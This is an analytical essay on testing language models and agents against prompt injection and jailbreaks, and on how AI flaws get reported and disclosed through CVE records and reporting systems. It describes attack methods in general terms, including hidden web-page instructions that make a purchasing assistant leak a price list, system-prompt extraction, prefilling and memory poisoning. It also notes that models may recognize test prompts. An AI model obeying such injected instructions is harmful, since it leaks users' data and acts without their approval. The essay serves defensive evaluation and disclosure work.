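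NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* lists several options useful for regression testing. Testers can set the number of responses per prompt and the threshold for counting a response as a failure. They can also fix the random seed, which should make garak's own random choices repeatable, though the model's answers may still vary.

The default scan in NVIDIA's auditing service makes about 79,070 requests, which is a lot to repeat after every small edit. NVIDIA therefore ranks probes in tiers by importance. The lowest tier includes separate probes for seven numbered versions of one jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Critics of technique catalogs predicted this sort of accumulation, though NVIDIA leaves all seven probes out of the default scan.

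A model can also do well because it recognizes the test. *garak* (2024), the design paper by Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, says well-protected models may detect some or all of the prewritten prompts. Garak now also has adaptive probes.

The team also has to decide what counts as a pass. In a report from AVID (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 253 of 256 attempts on one of garak's prompt injection probes. AVID gives this a green mark and a score of 98.8 percent, but garak marks a result as a failure if any attempt produces the unwanted behavior. If the next version of the model passed 250 attempts, the increase from three failures to six could easily be chance.

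*InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) stays closer to the layout of ATT&CK. It is a matrix of six tactics and 19 techniques, all of them attacks through prompts. In technique PI-T004, for instance, an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions by asking for a summary. Each technique has a YAML test with an ID, a name, a prompt, and one example each of a safe and a vulnerable response.

InjectLab's tester program lists the tests and copies the chosen prompt to the clipboard, but a person has to paste it into a chatbot and judge the answer. Howard says this makes the program unsuitable for continuous integration, in which software runs the tests automatically after each change. Automating it would require a way to judge the answers as well as send the prompts, because a model can obey an attacker in words that match neither example.

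### What a clean run shows

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each run. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1 percent. If the attack really worked more often than that, 300 clean runs in a row would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. To get the bound down to 0.1 percent, a team needs about 3,000 clean runs. Garak's default of five responses per prompt gives a bound of 45 percent for that prompt. (The 3/n shortcut gives 60 percent here, because it is inaccurate for very small n.)

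The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. If those attacks were independent random draws from the ones the agent will meet, the bound would still allow an attack success rate as high as 2.3 percent. But attackers don't draw their methods from a developer's test suite, and the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as those in the suite. Tests on English web pages, for example, can't provide a bound for Chinese ones.

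The runs also have to be independent. A team that collects five responses to each of 60 prompts has 300 responses, but if the model treats each prompt the same way every time, the team has only 60 independent results, and the bound is about 5 percent.

Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, attacks on it in coding environments succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the success rate would be about 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with a hundred. The attackers could adapt as they went, which should have raised the rates, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. An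 average failure rate hides these differences, so a team should also look at the results for each scenario. The figures also show that a team learns little about an attacker who can keep trying if it tests each scenario only once.

Garak's command-line tool calculates confidence intervals by default using bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results to estimate how much a score might vary by chance. A basic bootstrap doesn't help with a run that has no failures, because the resamples won't contain any either, so the team still needs the 3/n bound.

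OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own results in a September revision to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The revision also clarifies which tests OpenAI built after training the model, so the model can't have learned from them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A regression test should provide this kind of comparison between versions, but the comparison doesn't show how either version would handle attacks that nobody has listed.

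### Do listed attacks predict new ones?

Researchers compare a fixed list of attacks with an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack based on how a defense responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. On a selected set of scenarios, human participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time.

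Three of the 12 defenses trained models on examples of attacks, so their results show whether a model can generalize from a few observed attacks to the whole class. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign and every time against Circuit Breakers, another of the three.

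Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition research, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalize. Models became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate, averaged across the defenses, rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper attributes part of the problem to training examples that cover too few attack strategies.

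Scores on a fixed set of attacks may not rank defenses correctly. Nasr and colleagues say that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Newer models do much better on known attacks, but they still fail more often against adaptive ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1 percent of the time on attacks that people devised in a Gray Swan competition. They then tested seven models on 100 new scenarios with adaptive AI attackers. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 percent of scenarios when the attacker could make 150 attempts, and in 66 percent when it could make the full 320. The researchers had switched off Google's protections outside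 the model, so the finished product may do better.

The strength of the attacker made a large difference. Against three weaker attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted within 150 attempts in every or nearly every scenario. An unchanged model could therefore get a perfect score one month and a worse one the next only because someone had released a better attacker.

An attack may also fail because the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, describes an attempt at adaptive testing in which the attacking software received no useful feedback for most combinations of model and defense, so it couldn't improve its attacks. The paper rightly does not count this result as evidence of robustness.

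Passing every test in a technique suite is therefore good evidence that certain old attacks still fail, but it provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### Testing a property

A team can instead test for the weakness. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should always hold, and software generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. For the purchasing assistant, the rule could be that no untrusted content can cause an outgoing message without approval. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues describe a general version of this rule in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Their version, based on a long-established security model, bars an agent that has read untrusted data from authorizing a consequential action.

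Software can check the rule only if the team defines its terms. "Untrusted content" could mean anything that didn't come from the employee or the company's developers. "Outgoing message" should include calendar invitations and web requests as well as e-mail, because any of them could leak the price list. "Approval" could mean a recorded click by the employee on that particular message.

"Cause" is the hardest term, because nobody can be sure why a model did something. The team can avoid the problem with a stricter rule that requires approval for every outgoing message once the assistant has read untrusted content.

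The test software then generates cases. It can put instructions in web pages, attachments, calendar invitations and saved memories, vary the language and format, and give the assistant different jobs to do. After each run, it checks the log of sent messages. The test fails if a message went out without approval, whatever text led to it. An advantage of this check is that it doesn't need another model to judge the assistant's answer. Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable.

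The table shows two regression tests for the same finding, in which a hidden line on a supplier's page made the assistant e-mail a price list to the attacker.

| | Technique test | Property test |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Prompt injection | Unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) |
| Input | The supplier's page with the original hidden line | Generated pages, attachments, invitations and memories, in several languages |
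| Failure | The assistant e-mails the price list to the attacker | Any message goes out without a recorded approval |
| Meaning of 300 clean runs | The assistant obeys this page less than about 1 percent of the time | The rule fails in less than about 1 percent of cases from this generator |
| Simplest repair that would pass | A filter for the original line | An approval check before sending |

If the developers only added a filter for the original line, the technique test would pass, but the property test would probably fail as soon as it included a translation of that line.

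The team can make the property test more reliable by replacing the model with a small program that always requests to send a message, as though every attack had worked. If the approval check stops those requests, the attacker's wording no longer matters. Four ways to send a message, five kinds of untrusted content, and approval either present or absent make 40 combinations, and the team can test them all. The test now runs only ordinary code, so each combination needs only one run and the team doesn't need the 3/n bound. The test could still miss a way of sending messages that nobody listed, such as a new tool that fills in web forms.

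### How well do such rules hold?

Experiments with rules enforced outside the model are encouraging but limited. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defenses against an adaptive attacker over more than 20,000 attempts. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary application code to check each response before the user saw it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

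The 3/n formula, which would put the failure rate below 0.02 percent, doesn't apply here because the attacker learned from earlier attempts. The code makes the same check whatever the prompt says, which is a stronger reason for confidence. The team still has to define "leak" carefully, because a check for the exact text of a password would miss one that the model had spelled backwards.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The test was small, with one weak model and one type of adaptive attack. Progent can use a language model to write its rules, so some of the remaining attacks may have succeeded because a rule was too loose. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that researchers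 have tested most systems of this kind mainly on fixed benchmarks, which made earlier defenses look better than they were.

A rule like this also depends on knowing where text came from. An employee may paste a paragraph from a stranger's e-mail into a request, and the assistant will treat it as the employee's own words. The generated cases should include pasted text like this.

An assistant that never sends anything would pass the property test, so the suite also needs ordinary jobs to check that approved messages still go out. Strict rules can noticeably reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, which plans an agent's steps before reading outside text. It completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defense.

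### Where no simple rule exists

Jailbreaks are harder to test this way. A team can state the rule "never give dangerous instructions", but software can't reliably check whether an answer is dangerous. A narrower rule is that the model should treat the same request alike in every language and format. Software can generate the translations, but a person or another model still has to decide which answers are refusals.

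A well-chosen test case can sometimes be scored without judgment. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers harmless goals unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record some health measurements. The software only checks whether the agent made that exact tool call. Because the action is harmless, the model can't pass just by recognizing danger. The test measures how often the model obeys instructions in outside text, which is close to the weakness CWE-1427 is meant to describe, though the rate still depends on the attacker.

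The e-mail agent with 12 findings would need both kinds of test. A technique suite would have eight tests for its unauthorized tool calls, none of which uses a calendar invitation, while one property test could cover all eight and the invitation too. The team should still keep the eight original attacks, because rerunning them takes little effort and tests the whole product, including the model. The team has no rule that software can check for the three role-play findings, so it would have to keep a list of known jailbreaks, add new ones as they appear, and occasionally pay people to look for others.

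To write both tests, a team needs the attacker's original text and a description of the missing check. GitLab's public description of CVE-2024-3303 includes neither, so an outsider couldn't write either test from it.

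## Which structure serves disclosure

GitLab could keep those details out of the public record because whoever reported the vulnerability had presumably sent them privately. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a vulnerability tells the product's maker, the maker repairs it, and the two then agree on what to make public.

Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden line on a supplier's web page makes the purchasing assistant e-mail out the price list. The people involved must determine what is affected, how to reproduce the fault, who must repair it, when it counts as repaired, and what to publish. The table shows how much one label of each kind would help with each question.

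| Question | Technique: prompt injection | Weakness: unnecessary privileges | Effect: data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is affected? | Possibly any assistant that reads outside text | Assistants that can send e-mail without needing to | Only the product that leaked |
| How can others reproduce it? | The label gives the kind of input, without the text or settings | They can check the assistant's permissions | No help |
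| Who must repair it? | Unclear; it could be the model's developer or the assistant's | Whoever sets the permissions | No help |
| When does it count as repaired? | When the original attack fails, though a variation may still work | When the permission is gone | When leaks stop, or when people stop noticing them |
| What should the maker publish? | What monitoring staff should look for | What customers should change | How serious the matter is, and for whom |

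The weakness label works best here because the fault is in the permissions, which anyone with access to the settings can check. For a jailbreak, an analyst might have to leave the weakness column blank.

A vulnerability report needs evidence, whichever catalog label it uses. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, participants described receiving large numbers of AI-written reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Stig Palmquist, who spoke about the burden on open-source maintainers, asked for short reports with just enough detail to reproduce the problem, ideally with a test and a proposed fix.

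### How the CVE Program treats AI

The CVE Program opened its list to AI in 2024, when it adopted rules that apply to every technology. Notes from a workshop that October (CVE Program, 2024) summarize the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

Agreeing on actual cases was harder. When the program's AI working group asked its members which cases deserved a CVE number, it got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). The group published a blog post on February 18, 2025, and sought comments on it from CNAs and other AI groups, according to that month's minutes (CVE Board, 2025). In October it brought the board a draft playbook for companies that release AI products. The minutes of that meeting record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves, and a need to distinguish vulnerabilities precisely from weaknesses and exploits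 (CVE Board, 2025). MITRE had been drawing that distinction for ordinary software for almost twenty years.

The binding rules are in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25. Under these rules, a flaw is a vulnerability only if exploiting it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CNA may not grant or refuse a CVE number solely because a product uses AI.

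The product's maker usually decides whether a vulnerability gets a number, since a maker that is a CNA gets the first opportunity to assign one. If the vulnerability is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that oversees CNAs. If the Root concludes that the vulnerability exists, it must direct another CNA to assign the number. If the vulnerability is still private and the maker denies that it exists, the reporter has to open a dispute. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number anyway, so that people have a common name for the problem.

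Every record must give the vulnerability's type or cause. The program recommends a CWE label for this and doesn't require a technique label. Since August, a CNA that can't determine the type or cause may publish a record without it, but must add it once it has enough information. That exception could be useful for language models, though some records might lack a type or cause for years.

The rules are less definite about incomplete repairs. Suppose the assistant's maker blocks the hidden line, but the same line still works in French. The CNA may treat this as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. A technique label doesn't settle the choice, because both attacks are prompt injections. The weakness label "unnecessary privileges" makes it easier to see that the maker never repaired the original fault.

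The CVE Program is stricter about weakness labels in a six-month trial for leading AI companies that find vulnerabilities in other organizations' software. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, a human check and a complete CWE mapping. Companies are also expected to propose a repair where feasible. The trial covers software faults that AI helps to find, so it doesn't help anyone report a jailbreak.

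### A jailbreak of a hosted model

If a user gets ChatGPT to explain how to make a weapon, OpenAI decides first whether to assign a CVE number because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs reporters to separate safety channels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve numbers for faults on its own servers, so the jailbreak would be ineligible on both grounds.

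Excluding server faults makes practical sense because a CVE record is most useful to people who have to install an update, and OpenAI can change a hosted model without its customers doing anything. But a company that built a product on the model may want to know whether that product was exposed last month. The CVE Program has a tag for vulnerabilities in products that exist only as hosted services, so it evidently expects to list some of these vulnerabilities.

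The user could post the jailbreak publicly and ask for a CVE number. If OpenAI refused, a Root would have to decide, and it would probably refuse too. Under the CVE Program rules, a CNA should not normally count it as a vulnerability when someone bypasses an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or limiting attacks. The rule doesn't mention jailbreaks, but refusal training and content filters fit the description. A vulnerability should also have a security impact, such as giving the attacker more access, but instructions for a weapon don't give the user access to anyone's data.

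The user could reasonably reply that the rule makes an exception for defenses that are "fundamentally ineffective", and that adaptive attacks broke most of the defenses Nasr and colleagues tested. The Root would decide whether that is bad enough for the exception to apply.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends excluding most model behavior from CVE records. NVIDIA argues that such records only restate general attacks, and that a model almost never fails at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. It compares the model to the database in an SQL injection, which works as designed while the application around it lets the attacker in.

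The comparison suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. When a model trained to refuse weapons questions answers one, it has failed to do something its developer designed it to do.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes their behavior. The poisoned file is a distinct object that people can track. The same reasoning could extend to some jailbreaks of models that people download and run themselves. If version 2 of a model reliably refuses a request that version 1 answers, users of version 1 can fix the problem by updating.

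Prompt injection is much easier to disclose when it affects an ordinary product. In October 2026 GitLab disclosed that a logged-in user could insert crafted content into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make it run commands. The record, which CIRCL reproduces, lists the fixed versions as 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2. Customers can use those numbers to check whether they are affected and which update fixes the problem, even if they don't know what prompt injection is.

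### One form for every kind of flaw

People who find jailbreaks, or flaws with no attacker, need somewhere else to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present an open-source reporting system that accepts any flaw in any AI system. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little consistency. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd has seven fields, while MITRE's has 53. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously.

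They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and, because laws differ by place, where the reporter was. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people can use it on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

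FLARE-AI takes the reporter through eight steps, beginning with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime, and the reporter is told where to turn instead. The other two answers determine which questions come next. For instance, someone reporting a biased hiring tool can skip the questions about attackers. Six fields are compulsory, and a report can have up to 30.

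This is close to the third way of filing, since the reporter starts with what happened or could happen and adds other labels later. The labels are a weak point. FLARE-AI takes its harm categories from AIAAIC, which runs a repository of AI incidents, and bases its flaw categories on the OWASP Top 10 lists. The OWASP lists mix techniques, weaknesses and effects, so of two people reporting the same leak, one could choose Prompt Injection and the other Sensitive Information Disclosure. Longpre and colleagues chose well-known lists that their maintainers keep up to date. Anyone who adopts the code can substitute others, such as ATLAS for techniques and CWE for weaknesses.

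When the form is complete, the reporter can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers, or have the system send it. Possible recipients include AI developers, government security agencies, incident databases and the CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerabilities that affect several companies. If the report names a model, the system adds that model's developer and other relevant recipients to the list. Because the system routes reports mainly by the affected product, a report with no technique or weakness label can still reach the right people.

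Security researchers tried early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had found before. They ran into ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both. Any scheme that asks about causes needs that option, because reporters who don't know the cause would otherwise have to guess. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether the system leads to more reports or faster triage.

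Much of the plan comes from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal that Longpre also led. It called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that protect good-faith researchers from legal action and cover more than security flaws, and a way to pass reports to everyone a flaw affects. FLARE-AI provides the report form and much of the distribution, but the legal protection has to come from developers and lawmakers.

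*To Err is AI* (2024) describes an earlier exercise that tested how a developer might judge such reports. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacker conference, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety program paid for reports that showed the model's public documentation needed to change.

To judge a report against documentation, the panel has to know what the developer intended the model to do and how often it does something else, and a single offensive answer shows neither. An SQL injection is easier to judge because the panel can look at whose records came back. A useful report on a model's behavior therefore needs to state the expected behavior and give the results of repeated runs, which no catalog label contains. FLARE-AI covers part of this by asking which policy the flaw may violate and suggesting links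 to the developer's policies.

### Faults that several companies' models share

A jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot may well work on others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors, so the person who finds the jailbreak has to work out who to tell.

A researcher can use a technique label to work out whom to warn. For example, a researcher who reports a case of prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, can warn every company whose interface allows it without knowing why it works. A weakness label helps identify who can repair the fault. If the weakness is safety training that affects only the first few tokens, the lasting repair has to come from the companies that train the models. A company that only offers someone else's model can usually do no more than switch prefilling off or add a filter.

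Neither label proves that another model is vulnerable. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, developed a reporting scheme for AI security incidents with advice from twelve experts. The European standards body ETSI has adopted it as the basis for a standard. In a trial, three people used the scheme to label five incidents. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels people share by the number of different labels they used in total. They disagreed, among other things, on whether an incident could happen to other AI systems, and Bieringer and colleagues know of no standard way to assess that.

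The scheme describes a vulnerability by the attack it allows and the part of the system the attack targets, so it is organized mostly by technique. But it also records where the system's data, model weights and code came from. If two companies trained on the same poisoned dataset, that information could connect them even if their products had nothing else in common.

Under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code share one CVE number, while products with the same fault in separately written code should get different numbers. When products are vulnerable because they use another product, each gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that other product. If there isn't, they all share one.

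Suppose two purchasing assistants use the same language model, and a line hidden in a web page makes both leak price lists. Their makers could have used the model securely by leaving out the permission to e-mail outsiders, so each assistant gets its own CVE number and each maker has to fix its own product. But if the hidden line makes both assistants recommend the wrong supplier, there may be no secure way to have the model read strangers' pages and judge suppliers. The two assistants would then share a number. The attack technique is the same in both cases, so the CNA has to analyze the weakness to decide how many numbers to assign. If it is uncertain, it should assign separate ones.

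### What MITRE shares and what it publishes

MITRE set up AI Incident Sharing, which is connected to ATLAS, in 2024 to let organizations exchange anonymized information about incidents. Its form has 53 fields, 15 of them required, and is the longest that Longpre and colleagues examined. It accepts incidents involving any AI system, and its classifications cover impacts and harms.

The survey lists MITRE as sharing reports with others but not as offering a route to public disclosure. Outsiders mostly see the ATLAS case studies. This arrangement lets companies warn one another about an attack without telling everyone how to copy it. But a developer who doesn't take part may learn the technique without learning which weakness it exploited, because neither the form's classifications nor the ATLAS entries are organized by weakness.

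### Publishing without helping attackers

A detailed technique entry can serve as instructions for an attacker. Companies reduce this risk for ordinary software by withholding the details until a fix is ready, and OpenAI asks people who report vulnerabilities to do the same. But nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection or jailbreaks, so the details could be withheld indefinitely. The CVE Program leaves disclosure policy, including timing, to each CNA and recommends assigning a CVE number whether or not a fix exists.

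Supporters of technique catalogs can reply that secrecy mainly hurts defenders. Many jailbreaks appear on social media, according to Longpre and colleagues, and attackers have by definition used any technique that ATLAS rates "realized". Monitoring staff can't look for an attack they have never heard of. An entry can also describe an attack without including the text that carries it out. For example, defenders can learn from the ATLAS entry on context poisoning that they need to check an agent's memory, without seeing a sentence that would poison it.

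The reply is convincing for attacks already in use, but less convincing for techniques rated "feasible", because an attacker may first learn from the catalog that an idea works.

A weakness entry can instead be too vague to verify. A sample record in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* concerns prediction services from Google and Amazon, where an attacker could find out whether a particular person's data had been used in training. The weakness field contains only "Lack of appropriate privacy safeguard", so a tester would not know what to look for and a developer would not know what to change.

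The root-cause field is much better. The services returned a probability for every possible answer, and those probabilities differed slightly for data the model had been trained on. A tester can check for this by looking at a single response. A developer can return only the most likely answers, round the probabilities, or add noise during training. Supporters of weakness catalogs can fairly argue that the problem is badly written entries, and that an entry should state a condition someone can check.

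A precise description of a weakness can help attackers too, since an expert who knows that a service returns every probability could probably work out the attack. But working it out takes more skill than copying a prompt, and developers can use the same description to see what to repair.

The GitLab record from 2025 discloses too little. Under the current CVE rules, a record needs at least one public reference with information about the specific vulnerability, and that reference should not require a login. Both reports linked from GitLab's record require one. Customers can install the update, but outsiders have to rely on GitLab's own account of what it fixed.

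The parties can disclose the details in stages. For the purchasing assistant, the researcher could privately send the maker the hidden line, the model version, the settings and the number of successful attempts. The maker could remove the e-mail permission and then publish the affected versions, the weakness and a general description of the technique. If other companies' assistants might have the same fault, the CERT Coordination Center could send those companies the hidden line and give them time to test it before anyone publishes it.

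This makes the private reports valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. The organizations that receive the reports still have to store them, and a report sent to ten companies can be exposed if any one of them is careless.
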